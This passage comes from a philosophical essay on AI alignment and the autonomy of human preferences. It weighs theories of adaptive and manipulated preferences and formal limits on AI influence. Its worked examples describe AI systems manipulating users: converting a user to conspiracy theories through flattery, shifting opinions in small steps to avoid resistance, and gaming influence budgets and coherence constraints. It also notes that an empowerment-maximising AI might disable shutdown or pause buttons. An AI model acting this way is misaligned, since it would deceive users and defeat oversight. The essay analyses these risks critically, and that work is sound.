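Elster settled for treating autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning the desires left after we remove those formed in any of the irrational ways he lists. Colburn objects that we can't tell which ways belong on the list unless we already know what is wrong with them.

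An AI could also turn adaptation into character planning without giving the person any more choice. Suppose the robot announces that it will never let the cook near the plates. She thinks it over and deliberately learns to enjoy onions. She planned this change with full knowledge of her situation, so her new taste may be fine by Elster's standard. Her complaint is that the robot took away the plates to raise its own score, and a test based only on her response to the restriction would not detect this.

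Donald Bruckner defends many of the preferences that Elster's critique makes suspect. If a runner's knees give out and she comes to love swimming, it would be odd to call that love defective because she would still be running if she could. Bruckner's criterion is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection, and in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) he adds that she must also reflect on the process that formed it. This is sensible for the swimmer, whose injury was not chosen for its effect on her preferences. But the cook's reflection is part of her evaluative state, so a robot that can make her love onions may also be able to make her grateful for having been kept from the plates.

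### Influence that works only if hidden

Colburn proposes a condition that depends more on how a preference was formed. For him, autonomy is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A person doesn't decide for herself if a covert influence explains her preference. An influence is covert if it could explain the preference only while she was unaware of the influence. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and think they want it for its taste. If they learned about the advertisements, they would have to find another reason for wanting it or see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

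This condition suits AI better than endorsement does because it suggests a test. A developer could tell some users exactly how a system was trying to influence them and see whether the influence still worked. Flattery would often work less well after such an explanation, but the text reminders that Luke's doctor sends him about his heart medicine would work just as well.

Bruckner argues that Colburn fails to show that covertly formed preferences are defective. What caused a preference can differ from what sustains it, and both can differ from what justifies it. A woman who learns about the cinema's trick may go on wanting ice cream because ice cream is nice. If so, it is hard to see what is wrong with her wanting it now, even if the cinema was wrong to trick her. But the same reasoning would be too generous if applied to Bob. He may learn how the AI converted him and say he's grateful because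 the theories are true. To object to his new preferences, one would have to say that his reasons are bad, and not merely that their origin was hidden.

The AI could also prepare Bob for the disclosure. Natural Bob would refuse to watch if the AI announced that it meant to convert him. But after a month of flattery he might trust the AI completely, and it could then announce the plan and go ahead. The conversion would not be covert, although the flattery may have been. To block this, a designer would have to apply the condition to every influence from the beginning, including those that affect only how the person will react to later ones.

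### Would the person have resisted?

Christman's theory directly concerns the history of a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, gives its conditions, which amount to the following:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to that process, or would not have resisted it if she had attended.
2. Her lack of resistance did not result from factors that inhibit self-reflection.
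3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Whether an influence meets condition 1 depends on what the person involved would object to. Someone who wants a different kind of friendship after reading a novel would probably not have minded the novel's effect on her, but natural Bob would have resisted his conversion.

The result depends on when the person attends to the process and how much of it she considers. Suppose Alice's opinion stands at 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, and she resists any influence that she can see will move her by more than 5 points. An AI could move her to 100 in twenty steps of 5 without meeting resistance. She would have objected if she had considered all twenty steps at the start, but she may well approve if she considers them at the end. An AI can therefore pass condition 1 by changing Alice gradually, unless we ask Alice as she was before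 the process began. Asking the earlier self also has a drawback, because Jonathan would have resisted the vivid warnings that stopped him from phoning while driving, and few people think those warnings took away his autonomy.

Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, concedes two further difficulties. What someone would have done if she had reflected can depend on irrelevant accidents. She may also love playing the piano but hate the methods her teacher used. The accidents matter more when an AI is involved, because an assistant that detects when Bob is tired or lonely can time its influence accordingly. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman shifts the emphasis to whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on its history. This handles the pianist better, because she isn't alienated from her music. But feeling alienated is an evaluative state,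 and a thorough conversion would remove it.

Conditions 2 and 3 are harder to meet just by making the person approve, because exhaustion, hypnosis and self-deception impair reflection whether or not the person objects to them. But Mele notes that the rationality requirement covers only past reflection, and that Christman told him he wanted it to cover present reflection too. The difference matters for lock-in. The cook became fond of plates before the robot arrived, so her preference passes a test of how it developed, even while the robot works to keep her from outgrowing it. A theory meant to govern AI has to cover how people keep their preferences as well as how they get them.

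### Manipulated people who pass every inward test

Mele's later work contains cases designed to show that facts about a person's present mind cannot settle the matter. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) begins with two of them. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had misgivings about his cruelty, and he freely set out to get rid of them. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until last night, when a team of psychologists erased her values as she slept and implanted Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, reflects, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, and kills him. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for the murder he commits and that Sally is not responsible for hers, although the two have similar motives and powers of reasoning when they kill.

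Philosophers have explained the difference in two main ways. On bypassing views, Sally is not responsible because her new values bypassed her capacities to assess, endorse and sustain values. On manipulator-focused views, she is not responsible because she was subject to someone else's will. The table shows which cases each kind of view can explain.

| Case | Source of the person's values | Can bypassing explain reduced responsibility? | Can a manipulator explain it? |
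|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | Psychologists implant them overnight | Yes | Yes |
| Natalie | A freak electromagnetic storm changes her overnight | Yes | No |
| Ernie | A goddess designs him as a zygote so that he will perform a certain act 30 years later | No | Yes |

These cases concern responsibility for an action, which differs from the authority of a preference, but they are relevant to both. If Sally thanked the psychologists, her thanks would not justify what they did.

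An AI cannot pass a test against bypassing a person's capacities merely by making Bob approve, since his approval doesn't change how he was converted. But it could pass by first wearing down his capacities until there was little left to bypass. This could happen without any trick, since someone who asks an assistant to make all her decisions may lose the habit of making them. The test has a related gap in Ernie's case, because he never had earlier capacities for the goddess to bypass. A child whose assistant has helped shape her values from infancy would be in a similar position. A rule against bypassing therefore needs a further rule about developing and preserving the capacities.

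Gideon Yaffe's manipulator-focused view, which De Marco and Cyr examine, fits AI systems well. Yaffe compares two children who are each confined in a dark room, one by someone who wants to make him docile towards a monarch and the other by misfortune. The manipulated child has fewer lives open to him, because his captor would correct him if he started to become rebellious, whereas nothing would stop the other child. Yaffe allows that tracking and correcting someone in this way need not involve an intention. A recommender that learns to steer users back to the same material whenever they drift away could therefore count as a manipulator.

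But tracking can't be the only thing wrong with manipulation. De Marco and Cyr point out that Sally would be no freer if the psychologists died as soon as they had changed her. Likewise, a company would not restore Bob's autonomy by switching off the assistant after it had permanently converted him. Someone standing ready to intervene also doesn't seem to be enough to undermine autonomy. Suppose a neuroscientist would have forced a choice on Frank, but never needed to because Frank made it for his own reasons. Many philosophers think Frank is still responsible for that choice.

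Bypassing is also a matter of degree. In another of Mele's cases, Carl has given up snacks for six months. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him one extra, resistible urge a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time, or about nine times in all. Carl still seems responsible for those snacks, since he also gives in to ordinary urges. Bypassing theorists accept this and look for more nuanced conditions. For the regulation of AI, though, Carl's responsibility may be the wrong question. A company that did this to a million people would cause about 50,000 extra snacks a day, and it could be acting wrongly even if each person remained responsible for what they ate.

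### Legitimate value change

Nora Ammann has applied similar ideas to AI. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) argues that human values can change, which is the first premise in a series of essays on how AI systems can influence that change. She calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate depending on the process that produced it, borrowing the term from political philosophy, where it describes institutions' procedures. Her provisional criterion is how far the person whose values are changing determines the process and can still slow, stop or redirect it.

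Three of Ammann's characters come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it, but suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley has no opinion about jazz, but a recommender system keeps supplying videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. Finley's change has features of both, since nobody forced the videos on Finley, but the platform's commercial interests shaped the recommendations and its design may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

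Daniel's case draws on Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which people act on a partial grasp of a value that they hope to appreciate fully later. Her account is a useful addition to Christman's test because Daniel's earlier self could neither endorse a love of jazz nor judge it properly, but he could decide to find out. It also suggests that Derek's assistant would do better to help him try the writing life while making it easy for him to leave.

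An AI could still meet part of Ammann's criterion by changing the person. It could make Daniel suspect that he is missing something. It could also leave someone free to stop while removing any wish to stop, as it does with a Bob who can stop watching at any time. The ability to change course protects people only if their wish to do so can survive the process.

One reader objected that some good changes can't be interrupted safely, just as it can be dangerous to stop partway across a hanging bridge. Ammann accepted that her standard would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful with no way to back out, but she thought that abandoning the standard risked much worse. Her workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, also requires that AI systems not prevent legitimate changes. This requirement covers the robot that keeps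 the cook from onions, a case that a test of how preferences were formed would miss.

### Teachers, parents and therapists

Good teachers change what their pupils care about, and they watch for straying and correct it, much as Yaffe's captor does. They seem to differ from the captor in what they correct. A history teacher who marks down a bad argument but gives full credit to a good argument for a conclusion she rejects improves her pupils' ability to respond to reasons, while one who keeps pressing them until they agree with her narrows that ability. Designers could similarly check whether an AI tutor eases off when a student disagrees for good reasons or only when the student gives in.

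Parental influence is harder to fit into any of these theories. A small child has no settled values to consult and little capacity for critical reflection to bypass, and parents use rewards, prohibitions and their own example long before they can use arguments. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that parents must leave children able to choose their own lives as adults. The test then becomes whether the grown child can examine a value and give it up, rather than how the child acquired it. Even this standard is contested, because a devout upbringing closes off some ways of life, yet most people think parents may raise their children that way.

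Therapy shows that a ban on bypassing reason would be too strict. A patient with a phobia of spiders may already know that they are harmless. Exposure therapy reduces her fear by gradually bringing her closer to spiders, with little use of argument. This is acceptable because she asked for it, knows how it works and can stop. Christman adds that if someone needs therapy before she can reflect on her motives, she needs therapy to be autonomous. But the patient's consent comes from the values and preferences she had before treatment. If an AI had persuaded her that she had a phobia and needed treatment, her consent would count for much less, so even a test of how preferences were formed relies on some preferences that the AI did not produce.

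People use these practices even though philosophers haven't agreed on the theory. Carroll and colleagues note that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a unifying theory of how to assist someone whose self is changing, and they think AI assistants may be able to find acceptable compromises too. They compare this with elections, which people still hold even though theorems show that no method of combining different people's preferences meets every reasonable requirement.

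This is a good answer to anyone who thinks designers must solve the philosophical problem before building anything. But people tolerate influence from teachers and therapists partly because of their working conditions. A pupil has many teachers, who disagree with one another and see the pupil for only part of the day. A therapist answers to a professional body and sees a limited number of patients. An assistant may talk to someone every day for years, remember all of it, and push millions of other people in the same direction. Human practice shows that influence can be acceptable under the conditions in which teachers and therapists work, but it is much weaker evidence about influence from an assistant.

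*Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 2025) argues that in lasting relationships of this kind, a user's preferences develop through mutual influence with the AI. It proposes judging such relationships by whether they support basic psychological needs, including autonomy, which gives designers a goal besides approval. However, psychologists commonly measure whether this need is met by asking people how free they feel, and an AI could raise that score by making a dependent user feel free.

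### Has the original definition been given up?

If a designer excludes preferences formed through deception or by bypassing people's reasoning, a critic could say that human preferences alone no longer define the AI's objective. The objective also depends on a view about which influences spoil preferences, and the people concerned may not share that view. The converted Bob, for example, may not care how he came by his beliefs.

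Christman tries to keep autonomy closer to what people want. He says that for any process that supposedly undermines autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to be formed that way. It would be wrong, he argues, to call her non-autonomous for using unconventional means. She might hire a hypnotist to make her enjoy exercise. But whether her wish for hypnosis is autonomous depends on how she came to have it. One can keep asking how she came to have each earlier wish, or stop at conditions such as minimally rational reflection, which she meets or fails whatever she thinks of them. The critic is therefore right that the theory relies on something other than preferences.

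Defenders of autonomy can accept this and see it as progress. A standard based only on preferences could not distinguish Bob's conversion from Diana's workout when the numbers were the same. A rule against deception can distinguish them if the conspiracy material is false and the trainer is honest, and Bob's later enthusiasm cannot change that result. Preferences alone also could not determine which of Bob's selves to trust, so giving up the original definition loses little.

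Autonomy needs its own defence as a value, especially to people who care little for it. A novice may want to vow obedience to a religious order, and a dying man may prefer comforting falsehoods. An AI that aimed to make people as autonomous as possible would have a reason to talk the novice out of her vows and to make Friedman's obedient wife rebellious. Autonomy is easier to defend as a restriction on the AI's own conduct. That restriction would forbid the AI to trick the novice into joining the convent, but would still let her obey her abbess. The dying man could waive his protection against comforting falsehoods, as long as the AI had not influenced him to do so.

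Such a restriction still leaves the AI many choices. Taylor could become a cook or a teacher after an honest conversation about either career, and Derek's assistant could still choose which true stories to tell. The designer could require the assistant to give a balanced picture, but there are thousands of true stories about poets, and someone other than the assistant would have to decide which selection was fair.

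## Limits on influence written into the optimisation

A designer can restrict how an AI changes people by writing limits into the optimisation problem. The AI then looks for the highest-scoring policy that stays within those limits. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose such a scheme in *Constructive Alignment*. They think AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They expect that ParetoUD would too often recommend doing nothing.

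Their model has five variables at each time t:

- xₜ is the state of the world, including the person's circumstances.
- θₜ is the person's preferences.
- bₜ is the person's beliefs about the world.
- aₜ is the AI's action.
- mₜ is the way the system presents information, frames options and asks for input.

Here θ is narrower than Carroll and colleagues' evaluative state, because beliefs have their own variable. θ also has layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security. The AI's policy determines aₜ, while designers and institutions determine mₜ. Kanwal and Tran separate the two to show which effects come from the algorithm and which from the product's design. They are hard to separate for a chatbot, because its replies are both its actions and its way of presenting information.

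The AI tries to raise R*(τ), the person's true experienced well-being over a whole history τ. Nobody can observe R*, so the AI works with an estimate based on what the person does and says. It may use only policies that meet five constraints. Kanwal and Tran call the constraints meta-preferences, although the designer imposes them and the person may not share them.

| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
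| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t |
| Epistemic integrity | E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ) for every belief that shapes preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | In words only: the less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it should preserve their options |

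The sums run from t = 0 to the final time T. If the AI can meet a constraint by changing the person's preferences, that constraint is not a fixed standard. Kanwal and Tran don't test whether the AI can meet their constraints this way, so the tests and worked examples that follow go beyond their paper.

### Coherence and endorsement

D_coh measures how much the layers of someone's preferences disagree about what to do in the current situation, sₜ = (xₜ, bₜ), and γ discounts later disagreement. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a person who works to support a family but works so much that the family suffers. They suggest revising the work goal to fit the commitment to the family. But the person would meet the constraint just as well if they stopped caring about the family.

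Suppose Alice's cravings favour fast food 90% of the time and her values favour it 10% of the time. The disagreement is about 0.53 bits by Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest. Her assistant can reduce this to zero by helping her curb the cravings, or by weakening her concern for health until her values also favour fast food 90% of the time.

Kanwal and Tran describe ε_coh as the amount of conflict the system may induce, but the formula adds up all conflict, whatever its cause. If Alice's disagreement stays at 0.53 bits a day for 100 days, the undiscounted total is 53 bits. If the limit were 10 bits, the assistant would break it by doing nothing, so it would have to change Alice or her circumstances. Subtracting the conflict she would have had anyway would remove this need to intervene, but the assistant could still produce coherence by changing her values.

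Reflective endorsement turns final reward into a constraint. D_refl is high if the person, judging by their preferences at time T, would have preferred some readily available alternative to what happened. Both constant policies towards Bob satisfy this constraint, just as both were self-ratifying. Derek's assistant can satisfy it too, by letting his old ambition return just before T. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a longer window. This would rule out what Derek's assistant does, but not what Bob's does, because Bob remains a theorist for as long as the AI keeps showing him the material.

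### The influence budget

For bounded influence, the designer picks a baseline policy π₀ and measures how far the AI's policy π moves people's average preferences away from it:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where d is a measure of distance. B limits the total over all steps, and δ_max limits the gap at any one step. The baseline need not be inaction. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. An AI tutor could then give its pupils a love of novels if a human tutor would have done the same, but whoever chooses the human tutor is deciding which changes are welcome.

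The AI cannot get around the budget by making people approve of a change, because the change itself counts against it. This also makes the endorsement test harder to manipulate. Suppose Bob's position on a scale runs from θ = 0 (natural) to θ = 1 (conspiracy theorist), and his ratings change linearly with θ. He then rates showing conspiracies at −100 + 200θ and doing nothing at 10 − 110θ, so he prefers being shown conspiracies once θ exceeds about 0.35. Let δ_max be 0.2, with B large enough not to matter.

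| Bob's position | AI shows conspiracies | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firmly natural (θ = 0) | −100 | 10 |
| The same Bob after the maximum influence (θ = 0.2) | −60 | −12 |
| Already wavering (θ = 0.3) | −40 | −23 |
| The wavering Bob after the maximum influence (θ = 0.5) | 0 | −45 |

The firmly natural Bob would still object at the end, so his verdict can count against the AI, but the wavering Bob would end up endorsing the influence that changed his mind. With the budget, the circularity therefore remains only for people near a tipping point. Many people are near one when they make their most important choices. Taylor, for example, has no preference between cooking and teaching, so the slightest push could decide the choice. A budget of zero would prevent this, but it would also prevent most teaching and therapy.

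Another weakness of the formula is that it compares averages. Suppose that without the AI, a woman would stay at 0, neutral between two political parties. A policy that pushes her to +1 or −1 with equal chance leaves her average at 0, so it uses none of the budget, even though it is certain to move her by a full point. A company that tracked its users' average opinion would likewise find no effect from a feed that polarised them.

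Kanwal and Tran suggest other distances for when θ is itself a probability distribution, but the formula still averages before it applies the distance. If the woman would have voted for each party half the time, and the AI makes her certain to vote for one or certain to vote for the other, the average is still half and half.

A designer could instead compare the whole distribution of outcomes. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, is 1 in the woman's case. But if half of a feed's users would have ended at +1 and half at −1 without it, a feed that reversed everyone's politics would leave the distribution unchanged. Detecting the reversal would require knowing how each user would have turned out without the feed, which no experiment can show.

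Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but it limits Δ(t), the size of the gap at time t. If δ_max is 0.2, the AI can open a gap of 0.2 in one step, but it cannot move someone by 0.01 a week until the gap reaches 0.3. To limit speed, a designer would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

The effect of the total budget also depends on timing, because a lasting change counts against it at every remaining step. If B is 5 and δ_max is at least 1, the AI can make a lasting shift of one point only in the last five steps. It could therefore wait until the end of the period to influence the person, who would live with the change afterwards. If the company then measures the next period's baseline from the person's new preferences, the influence can accumulate. A shift of 0.2 a month, always in the same direction, comes to 2.4 in a year.

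### Factual accuracy

Under epistemic integrity, the AI's policy must not, on average, increase the error in any belief that shapes a person's preferences. The designer measures this error against a standard of evidence. Kanwal and Tran apply the rule only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements, and advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

If the conspiracy theories are false, this constraint protects even the wavering Bob, because his liking them doesn't make them true. One measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between someone's probability for a claim and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false). If Bob's confidence in a false theory rises from 1% to 99%, his score rises from 0.0001 to about 0.98, which violates the constraint.

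The rule also helps with Derek's assistant, which could steer him by choosing which true stories about poets to tell him. Suppose half of all poets are glad they became poets, and Derek estimates this correctly. If the assistant tells him only about unhappy poets and his estimate falls to 20%, his error has grown even though every story was true. The rule doesn't determine which stories to choose when two selections would leave him equally well informed but one would influence him more.

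An AI could still get around the rule by changing Bob's preferences, because the rule covers only beliefs that shape them. If the AI taught him to enjoy the theories without caring whether they were true, his beliefs about them would no longer shape that preference, and the rule would no longer stop the AI from misleading him. A designer could prevent this by listing the protected beliefs in advance.

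As with coherence, the formula doesn't distinguish what the AI causes from what would happen anyway. Kanwal and Tran say that a system should at least not worsen errors, but the formula rules out any increase in errors, whatever the cause. Suppose Bob's friends are about to make him a theorist permanently, and his preferences follow his beliefs. The AI must talk him out of the theories to meet the accuracy constraint. But if the baseline is what happens when the AI does nothing, Bob becomes a theorist in it, so keeping him natural opens a gap of 1. The limit is 0.2, so no policy meets both constraints.

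The two constraints could also conflict in ordinary teaching. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about education, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences. A tutor that corrected many such errors might use up its influence budget.

### Preserving people's options

The requirement to preserve options applies most strongly when a person's preferences are uncertain, conflicted or unstable. An AI could therefore weaken the requirement by making those preferences easier to infer. Once it has turned Taylor from undecided into a committed cook, it has less reason to keep a teaching career open. Kanwal and Tran say that the AI must not narrow a person's outlook while it is highly uncertain about their preferences. This rule would forbid the tactic, but they give no formula for detecting it.

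Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do give formulas, and they make the preservation of human power the AI's whole objective. Their AI doesn't estimate what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide set of possible goals, and for each goal g it calculates C_g, the chance that the person would reach g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

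I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, summed over all possible goals.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, can reach each result with probability ½. The squared probabilities add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, so that person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

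To combine the power of several people, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people,

which gives most weight to those with the least power. If ξ is 1 and two people have one bit each, no gain for one of them can make up for the other's losing their only choice. Protection of this kind matters because helping one user can harm others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a bystander whose actions would lead to many different futures without the assistant, but all lead to the same one with it.

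The experiments so far are small. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) reports that agents trained to increase the effect of a person's actions could assist in *Overcooked* and in a grid world with obstacles. An earlier version of Heitzig and Potham's work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), describes a robot that shared a small grid world with a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

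This objective removes one reason to convert Bob. Suppose he can reliably open any of eight websites, one of them devoted to conspiracies, and each counts as a goal. He has 3 bits of power whichever site he prefers, so the AI neither gains nor loses by changing his preference. Even if Bob would never again open the other seven sites, he has as much power as before, because he could still open them if he wanted to. Kanwal and Tran make a related point when they argue that one can't measure empowerment by external options alone if the AI also affects what people believe and want.

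The result also depends on who lists the goals. If the designer counts each brand of notebook as a separate goal, ten new brands add more to Derek's power than one new career. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it. This would probably make the AI more useful, but it would again give the AI a reason to change what people want. Suppose Derek wants to publish a book and has a 50% chance of succeeding. If the AI persuades him that he only wants to fill a notebook, which he can certainly do, the weighted sum with ζ = 2 rises from 0.25 to 1, even though his chance of publishing is no better.

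Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will act if those beliefs helped them reach their goals. It would probably disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help, and it might disable a pause button too if people relied heavily on the AI. They say it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable, since the AI would do these things only when doing so increased human power as the formula measures it. But this defence depends on the formula measuring power accurately, and they expect it to miss some important aspects. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

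### Well-being as the target

Kanwal and Tran's target, R*, covers both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. They don't say how to combine the two, but a simple version would be R* = F + wS, where F is flourishing, S is satisfaction and w is the weight on satisfaction. Suppose S uses Bob's ratings at each step, which rise from 10 to 100 once he is converted, and being deceived lowers his flourishing by 45 a step. Over a long enough period, converting him then gives a higher R* whenever w is above ½, so the AI can again raise its score by changing Bob's preferences.

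If w is 0, making Bob easier to please no longer raises R*. But then his preferences are only evidence of how well his life is going and no longer define the objective, so a theory of flourishing has to supply the standard. Someone must decide how much honesty, friendship and achievement matter, and the person concerned may disagree. If achievement counts for enough, the assistant should push Derek to write however much he hates it. The designer could instead keep satisfaction in R* and measure it by Bob's initial, counterfactual or idealised preferences, but would then face the difficulties of whichever standard they chose.

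The AI also acts only on an estimate of R*. If the conversion makes Bob sound happier, an estimate based on what he says may rise while his true well-being falls.

A defender could reply that the constraints are there to deal with this problem, and Kanwal and Tran say that pursuing the estimate alone would risk manipulation. But Bob's protection comes from the influence budget and the standard of evidence, not from the coherence and endorsement constraints, and Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the size of the budget and how to estimate factual error.

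They acknowledge that their constraints are not uniquely correct, and that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people are already heading towards addiction, discrimination or violence. They also concede that alignment is "underdetermined without further normative commitments" about which changes count as improvements, but claim that their framework makes such commitments explicit. This is an advantage, since a regulator can challenge a published influence budget more easily than the unstated values behind an engagement score.

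### Norms for the AI's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, a standard that requires no measure of how well someone's life is going. On their view, people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about these but not the final target. They point out that annotators who train language models already tend to judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether it satisfies their own preferences.

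For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant, which has roughly four parts:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants.
- When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and takes no side.
- It respects the values behind the person's requests, and lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them.
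- It respects other people's values too, and may refuse to help harm them.

Role norms can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's even though their numbers are the same. Nudging a tired client to exercise is part of a trainer's job, but converting readers to conspiracy theories is not part of a news service's job. Bob's later approval would not change what the news service was allowed to do. Designers would label the service, so they would not have to label each user in advance. Derek's assistant would not need to know whether he would flourish as a poet, because it would tell him what the life is like and leave the decision to him.

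The norms don't settle every case. An assistant that lets values change only in acceptable ways needs an account of which ways are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that the line isn't obvious. They leave the content of the norms to negotiation among everyone affected. Where people haven't agreed, designers could use norms that people would agree to, but then someone has to specify what those people would know and how they would bargain, much as with idealised reflection.

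AI systems can also influence the people who negotiate norms. Changing Bob's mind alone leaves the norm as it was, but a popular assistant could change what a whole society considers acceptable. Suppose 60% of the public use flattering assistants, and 70% of both users and non-users support a rule against flattery by chatbots. If half of the supporters who use these assistants come to like the flattery and stop supporting the rule, public support falls from 70% to 49%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that AI systems will adapt to norms as they evolve and perhaps help people negotiate new ones, which would give the systems more opportunities to shape the rules they follow.

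Public norms are harder for an AI to change than one user's preferences. Courts, professional bodies and rival companies all help shape them, and people can notice a change in a published rule more easily than a gradual change in someone's tastes. A regulator could also hold an assistant to the rules that were in force before its release, and discount later public approval that the assistant had helped to produce. But the older rules may be unjust, since many social norms are oppressive, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. People would need a way to revise the rules that doesn't depend on the assistant.
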